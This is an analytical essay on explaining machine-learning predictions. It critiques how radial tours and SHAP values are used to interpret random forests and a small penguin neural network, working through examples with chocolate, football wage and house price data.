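An analyst who removes the fat columns one at a time will see the relationship weaken only slightly each time and may decide that fat hardly matters. Removing both shows that fat matters exactly as much as sodium. The starting projection is therefore more reliable than the bar chart here, but rotating one variable again makes fat look less important than it is.

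The attribution can be correct even though the bars and the rotation disagree. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes an input's contribution to a prediction from its redundancy once the other inputs are known, and notes that a redundant input can still have a positive Shapley value. Each fat column contributes 0.5, yet removing either one would lose no information.

The result also depends on how the attribution divides credit between the two fat columns. If the model used only one of them, the marginal attribution would be (1, 0, 1), while the conditional one would still be (0.5, 0.5, 1). The projection is the same in both cases. When fat and sodium are correlated, adding a copy of fat can also shift conditional credit from sodium to fat. With a correlation of 0.6, the conditional values become 0.6 for each fat column and 0.8 for sodium, so fat's total rises from 1 to 1.2. The projection barely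 changes, and its correlation with the prediction is still 0.995.

*What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same effect for a different quantity, the information that each variable provides for singling out a person's record. Adding a duplicate of a variable lowers the original's Shapley value. It also lowers the value of any other variable that shares information with the duplicate, because that variable more often comes after one that has already provided some of the same information.

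In a real forest, a duplicate column can also change the model. The chocolate forest considers about three randomly chosen inputs at each split. These include at least one of the two fat columns 53 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for sodium. Fat therefore has more chances to enter the trees than it would with a single column, which may raise its combined credit. Kumar and colleagues objected to redundant inputs for a model whose predictions stay the same, but here the predictions can change.

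### Rotating inputs as a group

One remedy is to rotate both fat columns together. The tour would multiply their weights by one common factor and all the other weights by another, chosen to keep the total length at one. Reducing the fat weights to zero would give the third row of the table. The cheem viewer rotates one variable at a time, but its tour function can leave selected variables out of the projection. An analyst can exclude both columns to see the end of a group rotation, but not the frames in between. Excluding only one column as a duplicate would be a mistake, because the remaining column would keep only half of fat's weight.

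Another option is to compute attributions for groups from the start. *shapr* (2025), a package for conditional Shapley values, can treat a group of inputs as one player, revealing all its inputs together. This also reduces computation, since ten inputs form 1,024 possible sets but five groups form 32. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the group values are 1 for fat and 1 for sodium, the same as before the copy was added. Adding up the individual values afterward would give 1.2 and 0.8.

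Averaging would be worse. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing inputs in medical prediction, scores a group by the mean importance of its members, so highly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. That may suit its purpose, but here it would give fat 0.5 and sodium 1, which repeats the bar chart's error.

If one column is calculated from another, the analyst can use that fact instead. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders consistent with a known ordering of the inputs. Revealing total fat before calories from fat gives (1, 0, 1) in the original example with independent inputs. Both the bar chart and the one-variable rotation then show fat's full role, but the result depends on which column the analyst puts first.

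Features also need a common meaning to be grouped. Total fat and calories from fat belong together because each nearly determines the other. Sugars and fiber are both carbohydrates, but dark chocolates tend to have less sugar and more fiber than milk chocolates, so a single carbohydrate group would hide the contrast that best explains chocolate 22. A group attribution also gives only one number, whereas the projection needs a weight for every column. Dividing that number differently among the columns doesn't change the picture when they are exact copies, but it would for total and saturated fat, which are not.

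### How much 88 chocolates can settle

The out-of-bag prediction for one chocolate depends on only about 46 trees. If 55 percent of all the trees that could be grown without that chocolate would classify it as milk, between a fifth and a quarter of forests would still classify it as dark because of the random numbers used to build them. Spyrison and colleagues don't report how close the votes were for chocolates 22 and 84. Refitting the forest with several random seeds would show whether there is a stable error to explain.

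More trees would reduce this noise, but the sample would still have only 88 observations. In a sample that small, two unrelated inputs can easily have a correlation of 0.2 by chance, and ten inputs form 45 pairs. One product may also appear twice, since the script *preprocess chocolates* (2023) labels a second entry for the same Thorntons dark chocolate. If the two rows are identical, a tree that didn't train on one may have trained on the other, which would make the out-of-bag test too easy for that product.

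The finding about fiber depends on even fewer chocolates, because dark ones without fiber are rare. The forest was trained on few of them, and two or three more examples might change its prediction for chocolate 22.

Two other models could also help explain why the forest classifies chocolate 22 as milk. The same script fits a small boosted-tree model, and *Chocolate svm model predictions and shap values* documents a linear support vector machine, whose attributions the package now includes. If these models also classify the chocolate as milk when trained without it, its measurements are probably the cause. If only the forest does, the explanation has to involve how the forest uses those measurements, which the tour doesn't display.

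## Football wages and house prices

In their last two cases, Spyrison and colleagues use one forest to predict football players' wages from skill ratings and another to predict the sale prices of houses. They describe what they see in the viewer's scatterplots in terms of how a prediction would change, although the tour doesn't run the model again.

### Nine inputs from about forty attributes

The player ratings come from the 2020 edition of the video game FIFA, which scores real footballers on dozens of attributes. According to R Documentation's *fifa*, the dataset holds the 5,000 players with the highest overall rating. The nine inputs are age, a measure of body size, and seven skill scores: reaction, offense, defense, accuracy, movement, power and goalkeeping.

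Most of the skill scores are averages of highly correlated attributes. Offense combines ten of them, including dribbling and ball control. *FIFA 19*, a textbook chapter, reports a correlation above 0.9 between these two in the 2019 edition. As separate inputs, they would have caused the same problem as the two fat columns in the chocolate data. Merging the attributes removed much of the correlation before the forest was fitted.

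Merging doesn't help with correlation between groups and can increase it. Suppose attributes have a correlation of 0.8 within a group and 0.5 across groups. The average of ten attributes from one group and the average of five from another then have a correlation of 0.60, because averaging cancels much of what is unique to each attribute. Reaction is also both a separate input and one of the ten attributes in the movement score, so those two inputs overlap by construction.

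### Orderings and breakdown plots

Before using the tour, Spyrison and colleagues compare the SHAP values of Lionel Messi, an attacker, and Virgil van Dijk, a defender. They start with breakdown plots, which show the contributions for one order of revealing the inputs. *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) describes the calculation. It starts from the average prediction over the data, sets one input to Messi's value in every row, runs the model on the altered rows and averages again. The change in the average is that input's contribution. The first input stays fixed while the next is set in the same way, and so on until every row has all of Messi's values. Because the inputs not yet set keep their original values in each row, this is the marginal version of the calculation.

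The order in which features enter a breakdown plot can change which ones appear most important. For example, a random forest uses *FIFA 19* data to estimate the market value of the striker Robert Lewandowski. With one order, the plot assigns the largest contributions to composure, volleys, long shots and stamina. Averaging over 25 random orders assigns the largest contributions to five other attributes: ball control, dribbling, reactions, short passing and positioning.

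Spyrison and colleagues also used 25 of the 362,880 possible orders of the nine inputs. Reaction contributed strongly to both players' predicted wages, while offense and movement mattered only for Messi, and defense and power only for van Dijk. Messi's 25 values for reaction were unevenly spread, and some were much lower than others. The researchers took this as a sign that other skills, probably offense and movement, can substitute for reaction in the prediction.

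This is real evidence about the forest, because every step of a breakdown plot runs the model. If a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, the marginal calculation gives an input the same contribution in every order, however strongly the inputs correlate. Assuming that Spyrison and colleagues used the calculation above, the uneven spread means that the forest's response to reaction depends on the other inputs. But it doesn't follow that the other inputs can replace reaction, as three small models show. Each has two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean zero and variance one, and each predicts 3 at the observation (3, 3):

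| The model returns | Contribution of $x_1$ if revealed first | Contribution of $x_1$ if revealed second | Prediction if $x_1$ falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the inputs | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| The larger input | 2.44 | 0.00 | 3 |
| The smaller input | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0 |

When the model returns the larger input, either input can replace the other, and $x_1$ contributes nothing once $x_2$ is known. When it returns the smaller input, the output is high only if both inputs are, so $x_1$ contributes most when it comes second. Both models produce two clusters of contributions, so an analyst would have to sort the 25 orders by whether offense came before reaction to tell the models apart. If reaction contributes less after offense, the two features act as substitutes in the forest's prediction for Messi.

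Even then, the substitution might occur only for players who don't exist. The altered rows include goalkeepers with Messi's offense score, and the forest's predictions for such players may mean little.

Because the 25 values form clusters, it also matters whether the plot shows their mean or their median. Spyrison and colleagues call the large dots medians in the text and means in the caption. A SHAP value is a mean. With two clusters, the mean can lie between them, but the median of 25 values always lies in one of them.

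### Why Messi stays on the right

At the start of the tour, Messi is far to the right, among the players with the highest wages. Spyrison and colleagues report that when they removed either offense or reaction, the other took its place and Messi stayed far to the right. When they raised the weight of defense, he moved sharply to the left. They concluded that his high wages are mostly attributable to offense and reaction.

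The researchers treat movement as a sign of sensitivity, but applying that rule here leads to the opposite of their conclusion. Messi's position changed little when offense or reaction left the projection and a lot when defense entered it, so by this rule defense is the important skill. The researchers' conclusion is more plausible, but they drew it from the attribution they were supposed to be checking.

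One skill replaces the other partly because removing an input automatically enlarges all the other weights. If offense and reaction both start with weights of 0.65, removing either raises the other's weight to 0.86. Messi then stays on the right because he is excellent at both, and he would stay there even if the two skills were unrelated among players in general. In the small example, the inputs are independent, but the observation at (3, 3) is still 3 standard deviations to the right of the average after one input is removed, down from 4.24.

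The tour also can't show whether the skills are interchangeable in the model. All three models in the table divide the credit equally at (3, 3), so the weights are (0.71, 0.71) and the points move the same way for each model. Yet lowering $x_1$ to zero leaves the prediction unchanged in one model and reduces it to zero in another.

Whether two skills are interchangeable in the data depends on all the players, so an analyst should watch the whole cloud of points. If offense and reaction have correlation $\rho$ and equal starting weights, the players' positions before and after removing one skill have a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is 0.71 for unrelated skills and 0.97 for a correlation of 0.9, so removing one of two strongly correlated skills leaves nearly everyone in the same order. Computing the correlation between the two columns is a faster way to check whether the skills are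 interchangeable.

The cloud may also be unrepresentative. Spyrison and colleagues display only 500 of the 5,000 players to keep the plot readable. The package's version of the data keeps the first 500 rows of a table sorted by overall rating, so the plot probably shows the 500 highest-rated players. A weak attacker gets into that group only by being very good at something else, which makes offense and defense look more opposed than they are in the data used to fit the forest.

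The substitution in the tour therefore shows only that Messi scores highly on both skills. It doesn't show that the skills are interchangeable in the data or in the model. Only the breakdown plots offer some evidence about whether they are interchangeable in the model.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes the "compensation effect", in which an important input gets a low score because a correlated input can make up for its absence. A model refitted without the first input would be almost as accurate, but the original model may still respond strongly to that input. Zhu and Apley consider such low scores as serious a problem as extrapolation, particularly if someone might later change one input independently of the other. A club would do this if it trained only its players' reactions.

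### What would change if defense counted for more

Spyrison and colleagues write that Messi's predicted wage would be much lower if defensive skills played a larger role in the prediction. The thesis chapter, *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour*, says the gap between his predicted wage and the mean would be halved "if Messi's tree SHAP attributions were at these levels". But the tour only shows Messi's position on the horizontal axis moving toward the average.

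It is also unclear what is supposed to change. The attributions follow from the model, the data and the player, so they can't change by themselves. If the player changes, the effect may even go in the opposite direction. Suppose that Messi is 2.5 standard deviations above average on offense and on reaction and 1.5 below average on defense, and that the three weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.14. His position is then 3.29. Raising the weight of defense to 0.8 in the tour is like asking what a different league would pay him. The other two weights fall to about 0.42, and he moves to 0.92. If the weights stay the same but his defense improves to 1.5 above average, he moves to 3.71.

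Even the answer to the first question depends on the sign of a small number, as it did for the sodium in chocolate 84. If the weight of defense started at −0.14, the tour would take it to −0.8. Messi would then move only from 3.71 to 3.32, and a reader would not conclude that his wage had plummeted.

A ceteris paribus profile answers the second question for the actual forest, because it runs the model for each new value $z$ of the chosen input $j$:

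$$h_j(z) = f(x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, z, x_{j+1}, \dots, x_d).$$

The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses the example of a 47-year-old man who traveled first class on the Titanic. A random forest gives him a 24.6 percent chance of survival. Changing only his class to second lowers this to 5.4 percent, and changing it to deck crew raises it to 45.4 percent. The chapter stresses that such results describe the model, not the world. A model of cancer survival can show how its output depends on the treatment entered, but estimating how a different treatment would affect the patient requires a causal model.

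The example also shows the problem with correlated inputs. The imaginary crew member still has a ticket that cost 25 pounds, because the profile changes only the class. The chapter gives the example of a tiny apartment with very many rooms. A profile for Messi's defense would likewise include players who attack like Messi and defend like van Dijk. The forest's training data contains few such players, if any, so the far end of the profile would be unreliable.

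*FIFA 19* includes profiles for Lewandowski's market value. Changes in ball control and reactions affect his estimate most, but he is already at or near the top of all four profiles shown, so higher ratings would add little to it. The chapter leaves Messi as an exercise for the reader, which should be quick because the software computes 101 predictions per profile by default. Biecek had already included ceteris paribus plots in an R package (*DALEX*, 2018) before co-writing the radial tour paper.

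The same chapter shows why a scatterplot of observed data can't replace such a calculation. In the data, players' market value rises with age until between 25 and 30, then falls. In the models' average profiles, age alone doesn't raise young players' value, and it lowers the value of players over about 25. The chapter suggests that young players are worth less because they are less skilled, and the models account for skill separately. A radial tour that gave age the full weight would show the rise and fall in the observed data, even though the models respond to age differently.

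### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects for correlated inputs. The method divides the range of one input into small intervals. For every observation in an interval, it runs the model twice, once with the input at the lower edge and once at the upper edge, and keeps the observation's other inputs as they are. It averages the differences within each interval and then adds up the averages from left to right. Before centering, the estimated effect of input $j$ at the value $x$ is

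$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\bigr],$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of observations in it, $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other inputs of observation $i$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$.

Every point the model evaluates is close to a real observation, so there is little extrapolation. If we instead averaged the predictions for players with good reactions, the result would include the wages they earn for their offense, which also tends to be good. Comparing each player with a slightly altered copy of the same player removes the contribution of offense when the model has no interactions.

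Apley tested accumulated local effects on 200 observations of two nearly equal inputs, with the response $x_1 + x_2^2$. A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well but made poor predictions in the empty corners of the input space. These predictions badly distorted the partial dependence plots, which average the ceteris paribus profiles of all observations. The accumulated local effects stayed close to the true line and parabola. In 50 repetitions with noisy data and neural networks, they were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were useless.

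The method also correctly gives $x_2$ no effect in the earlier constructed model $f = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.9. It gives practically the same result for $h$, which returns $x_1$ unless the inputs differ by 2 or more. A ceteris paribus profile for $x_2$ at (2, 2) is flat for $f$, but for $h$ it drops from 2 to 0 when $x_2$ reaches zero. The drop correctly describes $h$, but hardly any observations with $x_1 = 2$ have an $x_2$ that low.

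Accumulated local effects are averages over observations, so they can't explain why the forest predicts high wages for Messi in particular. They are also harder to interpret when inputs interact. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* works through the model $(x_1 + 1)x_2$, where the inputs are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence of $x_1$ is flat, which wrongly suggests that $x_1$ has no effect. The accumulated local effect is $(x_1^2 - 1)/2$ plus a constant, so it falls and then rises. This is right for the observations that occur, since raising $x_1$ lowers the prediction when $x_2$ is negative and increases it when $x_2$ is positive. But if the inputs were independent, the accumulated local effect would also be flat, so the curve reflects the correlation as well as the model.

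For models with strong interactions, Apley recommends looking at pairs of inputs. The version for pairs compares the rise in the prediction when both inputs increase with the sum of the rises when each increases alone, using only observations near those values. A negative result for offense and reaction would mean that the skills are partial substitutes in the forest's predictions for real players. Few players are close to Messi on both skills, so the estimate would be least certain near his values. The calculation for a single input takes two predictions per observation, or 10,000 for all the players, compared with 250,000 for a partial dependence plot with 50 points.

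### A house with a large lot

The housing data contain 338 sales in North Ames, a neighborhood of Ames, Iowa. A random forest predicts the price from lot area, overall quality, year built, living area, number of bathrooms, number of bedrooms, total number of rooms, garage area and the year the garage was built. Spyrison and colleagues didn't merge correlated inputs this time, although larger houses tend to have more rooms and many garages are as old as the house.

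House 74 sold for much more than the forest predicted. The comparison house has a similar predicted price, which was accurate. Lot area makes up a large share of house 74's attribution but almost none of the comparison house's. House 74 starts further to the right in the projection, and removing lot area brings the two houses together. Spyrison and colleagues conclude that the forest undervalued house 74 because it didn't make enough use of lot area.

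In the paper's description of the animation, house 74 moves left and the comparison house moves right as the weight of lot area shrinks, but in the thesis the comparison house stays where it is. The thesis also switches between lot area and living area, and at one point attributes the unusually large importance to living area. The paper mentions only lot area, which agrees with the figure captions in both versions.

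We learn little about the forest from either description of the movement. Suppose that lot area has a weight of 0.8 and a combined score for everything else has a weight of 0.6. If house 74 scores 4 on lot area and 1 on the rest, and the comparison house scores 0 and 1, they start at 3.8 and 0.6. Removing lot area raises the other weight to 1 and puts both houses at 1, so the comparison house moves right only because that weight grows. If both houses scored 0 on the rest, the comparison house would stay still and house 74 would join it, as in the thesis. In both cases, the houses meet because they have similar scores on the remaining inputs.

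The forest predicts similar prices for the two houses, but lot area contributes much more to house 74's predicted price. The other inputs together must therefore contribute more to the comparison house's predicted price. The projection doesn't show this difference because it applies house 74's weights to both houses.

The conclusion about lot area may still be correct. Scaling discards the dollar amounts, so lot area can have a large share of the attribution even if its effect in dollars is too small. An analyst would need the unscaled SHAP values to see how much the forest added for the lot. Spyrison and colleagues also say that house 74 would have a smaller residual in the attribution projection, but positions on that axis aren't prices, so the house has no residual there until someone fits a line that converts positions into dollars.

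The low prediction may have other causes. Forests tend to underestimate the highest values and overestimate the lowest, which *FIFA 19* calls "shrinking to the mean", so an unusually expensive house would probably get too low a prediction whatever made it expensive. The price may also reflect features missing from the forest's nine inputs, such as the house's overall condition, the year of its last remodeling or the area of its basement, all of which are in the full dataset.

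A ceteris paribus profile for lot area would show how the extra land affects the forest's prediction. A tree makes the same prediction for all lots larger than its highest split on lot area, so the profile must eventually become flat. If it is already flat well below the size of house 74's lot, the land beyond that point adds nothing to the predicted price, which would support the researchers' explanation.

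The tour can also help test whether the forest makes too little use of lot area. When lot area has the full weight, the viewer's second scatterplot shows the residuals against lot area for all 338 houses. If the forest makes too little use of lot area, it should undervalue other houses with large lots too. If house 74 is the only large-lot house it undervalues, the cause is more likely something particular to that house. The residuals should come from out-of-bag predictions, but the package's code for this dataset uses all the trees, including those trained on the house being predicted. The forest's error for a new house similar to house 74 would therefore probably be even larger.

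The thesis suggests that boosted trees might avoid the error, because each new tree is fitted mainly to what the earlier trees predicted badly. To confirm this, a boosted model trained without house 74 would have to predict its price more accurately. A model trained with the house could have a smaller residual just because it fitted that one unusual price.

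## A small neural network on the penguin data

In the four cases so far, the tour displayed observed data without running the fitted model again. In *Diagnostics for classification models*, Cook and Laa instead simulate thousands of penguins, label each one with a neural network, and tour the labeled points, so the picture shows the model itself. They conclude that SHAP was right about one input and overstated the others. The network is small enough to check this conclusion by hand.

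### One Gentoo in 79

The network comes from *Neural networks and deep learning*, another chapter of the same online book. Its four inputs are the penguins' bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. Two hidden units each compute a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Three output units, one per species, each compute a weighted sum of the two hidden values plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. The network has 19 parameters, ten in the hidden units and nine in the output units.

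The training set has 221 birds and the test set has 112. The network classifies 107 of the test birds correctly, an accuracy of 0.955. In the training set it makes six errors, and one of them is a Gentoo that it takes for an Adelie. These are the bird's SHAP values, with row totals added:

| Probability of | Bill length | Bill depth | Flipper length | Body mass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
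| Adelie | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Chinstrap | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Gentoo | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.08 |

Each column adds up to zero, because any probability that one species gains must come from the others. The totals are the differences between the bird's probabilities and the average ones. If the average probabilities match the species' shares of the training data (44 percent Adelie, 20 percent Chinstrap and 36 percent Gentoo), the network gave this bird about a 57 percent chance of being an Adelie and a 43 percent chance of being a Gentoo. Adelies started 8 points ahead of Gentoos because the training data has more of them, and the bird's measurements added only 5 points to that lead.

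Cook and Laa compared the bird's attribution for "Gentoo" with those of the other Gentoos in the training set. It was similar for three of the measurements but very different for body mass. Scatterplots showed that the bird is unusually light for a Gentoo, so they concluded that its low mass caused the error. They reached this conclusion without a tour, using the same kind of comparison that could have explained penguin 243.

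### How Kernel SHAP computes the values

The Shapley values come from the R package kernelshap. It implements Kernel SHAP, which works for any model and obtains the values from a regression instead of averaging over feature orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

With four inputs, there are 14 ways to reveal some of them but not all. For each, the package takes the background data, here all 221 training birds, and overwrites the revealed columns with the values of the bird whose prediction it is explaining. It runs the network on the altered rows and averages the predictions. It then subtracts the overall average prediction from each of the 14 averages and fits a linear regression to the differences, using a 0/1 indicator for whether each input was revealed. The coefficients are the SHAP values, and they must add up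 to the bird's prediction minus the overall average.

The regression gives the sets different weights. For a set $S$ of revealed inputs out of $d$, the weight is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four inputs, each set of one or three inputs gets a weight of 1/4, and each set of two gets 1/8. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For example, in the earlier model $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), revealing $x_1$ alone gives 3, revealing $x_2$ alone gives 4, and revealing both gives 9. The two single-input sets have equal weights, so the regression finds the two numbers that add up to 9 and are as close as possible to 3 and 4. It splits the surplus of 2 equally and returns 4 and 5, the same values as averaging over the two orders.

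According to RDocumentation's *kernelshap*, the package evaluates every set of inputs when there are at most eight, so the penguin values have no sampling error for the given background data. Explaining each bird takes 14 × 221 = 3,094 predictions on altered birds.

The book instead describes replacing absent variables with their average values and then computing a prediction. The package averages the predictions, not the inputs, and the manual for an earlier version, R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, gives the same steps as the package. The two procedures agree for a linear model but can differ a lot for a classifier. Suppose a third of the birds have a standardized mass of 1.4 and the rest −0.7, and a model returns 1 for "Gentoo" above 0.5 and 0 below. When mass is unknown, the package's procedure gives an average prediction of one third, while the book's procedure uses the average mass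 of 0, for which the model returns 0.

The package's procedure produces marginal Shapley values, whereas Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations. They approximate those expectations by averaging over background rows if the inputs are independent, and by plugging in average inputs if the model is also linear. Penguin measurements are far from independent, so the values in the table may be poor estimates of the conditional ones. They are exact as marginal values, which describe what the network computes, so any fault must lie in what people infer from them.

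### A tour of the network's own predictions

To see the network's boundary between Adelies and Gentoos, Cook and Laa simulated 10,000 birds. They drew each measurement independently and uniformly between its lowest and highest observed values, labeled each bird with the network's prediction, and left out those labeled Chinstrap. This gave them a prediction grid with random rather than evenly spaced points.

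The idea goes back to *Visualizing statistical models*, in which Wickham, Cook and Hofmann recommend displaying a model in the space of the data. They warn that regular grids create distracting patterns and that uniform random points look like a continuous surface only when there are many of them. To isolate a boundary, they keep only the points where the two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities.

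If the boundary is flat, some projections show the two colors meeting along a sharp line. In others, the colors overlap around the line because the view leaves out part of the direction in which the prediction changes. Rotating an input out of a sharp view therefore blurs the line if the boundary depends on that input, and leaves it sharp if it doesn't.

Cook and Laa started from a two-dimensional view that set body mass against a combination of the other measurements, since the SHAP values had pointed to mass. They then used the radial tour to look for a sharp line and found one that depended almost entirely on body mass, with a small contribution from bill depth and a tiny one from bill length. They concluded that the SHAP values were correct about body mass but gave too much weight to bill length and flipper length.

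The tour of the simulated birds shows that this network does not rely most on flipper length to tell Adelies from Gentoos. The cheem viewer can't show this. In the observed data, flipper length alone separates the two species very well, with averages about 4.1 within-species standard deviations apart, compared with 2.9 for body mass. An analyst who toured the real birds could easily conclude that flippers matter most, which would be true of penguins but not of this network. The starting view also matters less, because a view based on a wrong attribution would show a blurred boundary, and the analyst could keep rotating until it sharpened.

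### Deriving the boundary from the weights

*Neural networks and deep learning* prints the network's weights, which allow a rough check that Cook and Laa did not carry out. Softmax gives the highest probability to the species with the largest output, so the Adelie–Gentoo boundary lies where those two outputs are equal. If the hidden units have the values $h_1$ and $h_2$, the Adelie output minus the Gentoo output is

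$$0.098 + 1.757\,h_1 - 1.076\,h_2.$$

When both hidden units are active, each is a weighted sum of the standardized measurements. Substituting those sums gives

$$0.42 - 0.34\,\text{bill length} + 0.34\,\text{bill depth} + 0.03\,\text{flipper length} - 1.16\,\text{body mass}.$$

Scaled to length one, the four slopes are about (−0.27, 0.27, 0.03, −0.92). Body mass has by far the largest weight and flipper length has almost none, as the tour showed. The weights for bill length and bill depth are equal in size, but Cook and Laa saw only a tiny contribution from bill length. This may be because someone steering the tour by eye can stop when the line looks sharp enough.

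The weights may also be the cause, because they don't seem to come from the network the book describes. With ReLU, the second hidden unit is zero for many birds. For those birds the difference above is never negative, so the network can't choose Gentoo over Adelie. If only the second unit is active, its value has to exceed 0.09 for the network to choose Gentoo over Adelie, but it is about 0.04 for a bird with the average Gentoo measurements. With these weights, the network would classify roughly half of all Gentoos as Adelies, but the book reports two out of 119.

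Without the ReLU step, the same weights fit the reported results much better. An Adelie or Gentoo with average measurements for its species then gets a probability of about 80 percent for the correct species, and an average Chinstrap gets 98 percent. The book specifies ReLU in its code but calls this "linear activation" in its text, and according to a comment in the code, the saved model seems to depend on the machine. The printed weights may come from a different version of the network. The slopes are the same for linear units as for active ReLU units, so they are still usable as a rough guide, but only someone with the saved model could confirm which version the weights came from.

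### Whether SHAP overstated the other inputs

Cook and Laa compared SHAP values for three species with a boundary between two. Subtracting the Gentoo row of the table from the Adelie row makes the comparison fair, and gives −0.01 for bill length, −0.17 for bill depth, 0.03 for flipper length and 0.20 for body mass. Bill length and flipper length therefore get almost no attribution for the choice between Adelie and Gentoo, which agrees with the tour.

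Those two inputs have larger values in the original table because they count against Chinstrap. The slopes for all three pairs of species, calculated from the printed weights in the same way, show what bill length does in the network:

| Difference between outputs | Bill length | Bill depth | Flipper length | Body mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelie − Gentoo | −0.34 | 0.34 | 0.03 | −1.16 |
| Chinstrap − Adelie | 4.13 | 0.28 | −0.99 | −2.35 |
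| Chinstrap − Gentoo | 3.79 | 0.62 | −0.96 | −3.51 |

Bill length has the largest slope for both comparisons that involve Chinstraps. The misclassified bird's bill length lowered its probability of being a Chinstrap by 0.13 and raised the other two probabilities by about equal amounts. Cook and Laa couldn't see this effect because they had removed the Chinstrap region from the display, and their criticism of the SHAP values for bill length and flipper length is mistaken.

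The value for bill depth, −0.17, is nearly as large in magnitude as the 0.20 for body mass, although its slope is less than a third as steep. A contribution also depends on how far the bird is from average. The lightest Gentoo in the public data weighs 3,950 grams, only about 0.3 standard deviations below the average for all penguins. The average Gentoo's bill is 1.1 standard deviations shallower than the average for all penguins. For a bird with both values, body mass would add about 0.37 to the difference between the outputs, and bill depth would subtract about 0.38. A correct attribution should therefore give the two features contributions of nearly equal size for a light Gentoo whose bill depth is average for its species. This check is only approximate, since the published values are for probabilities and the slopes are for the outputs before softmax.

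Cook and Laa also object that SHAP doesn't take global importance into account. That is true, but a local attribution isn't supposed to. Body mass matters greatly to the network in general, and would contribute −1.28 to the difference for a Gentoo of average mass. This bird is so light that most of the usual contribution toward Gentoo is missing, which is why comparing it with other Gentoos was so informative.

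We can also use the slopes to estimate what would have corrected the error. If the bird's probabilities were 57 and 43 percent, about 200 extra grams would have changed the prediction to Gentoo, as would a bill about 1.5 millimeters shallower or 4 millimeters longer. The change in mass is less than half a standard deviation among Gentoos, while each bill change is about one and a half standard deviations. This supports Cook and Laa's explanation that low mass caused the error, but a proper test would be to run the network on a few altered copies of the bird.

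They also conclude correctly that the network is a poor one. When they plotted the training birds over the simulated ones, they could see that the boundary doesn't follow the gap between the two species, and that a more oblique line through body mass and bill depth would separate them better. The averages for Adelies and Gentoos are about 4.4 within-species standard deviations apart in the direction the network uses, but about 7 apart on standardized bill depth minus standardized body mass. No SHAP value for a single bird could have shown this, because an attribution describes the existing model and doesn't compare it with a better one.

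### The impossibility theorems

A mismatch between SHAP values and slopes is therefore not a sign of error. In larger models, there may be no reliable way to get from one to the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. SHAP is both complete, meaning that the values add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

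A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be uniform between −2 and 2, and let $f(x) = x$. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the SHAP value is 1. Now let $g$ equal $2 - x$ when $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and equal $x$ everywhere else. It has the same value at 1 and the same average, so its SHAP value is also 1. But near $x = 1$, $f$ rises and $g$ falls. An analyst who knows only that the model is one of these two can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the prediction. If the class of models is rich enough to contain such a $g$ for every $f$, the attribution gives no information about the direction of that change.

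Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that attribution methods with a few reasonable properties can fail at specific tasks, such as describing a model's local behavior, finding inputs that it relies on wrongly, and advising people how to change an outcome. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can have all of these properties at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

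The theorem hardly applies to the penguin network. With two hidden units, the outputs are either linear or made up of at most four linear pieces, which is too few for the slope to reverse only in a small region around one bird. If the model is linear, an analyst can recover the slope exactly by dividing the SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean, unless that distance is zero. This calculation would not be justified for a network with thousands of units.

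There seems to be no direct rebuttal of the theorem. The closest reply, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), is more of an extension, about when an explanation does provide information. It starts from the set of models that the user considers possible. The prediction for one observation narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it further. The paper defines an explanation as informative if, for some random samples of other observations, it rules out patterns of predictions that were still possible before.

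By this definition, marginal SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth and uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can fit any sample with leaves so small that they contain none of the points on which the SHAP values depend, so it can predict anything on the sample without changing those values. The same is true of models that just add up a separate function of each input. Their SHAP values faithfully give each function's value minus its average, but still give no information about how the model treats the next case.

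Günther and colleagues suspect that local explanations are useful for every observation only when the model is already simple. The penguin network is simple, although their theorems for SHAP concern trees and other piecewise constant functions. Their positive results are also weaker than they may seem, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out some behavior that has positive probability, even in a tiny region. An informative SHAP value therefore does not necessarily reveal a slope.

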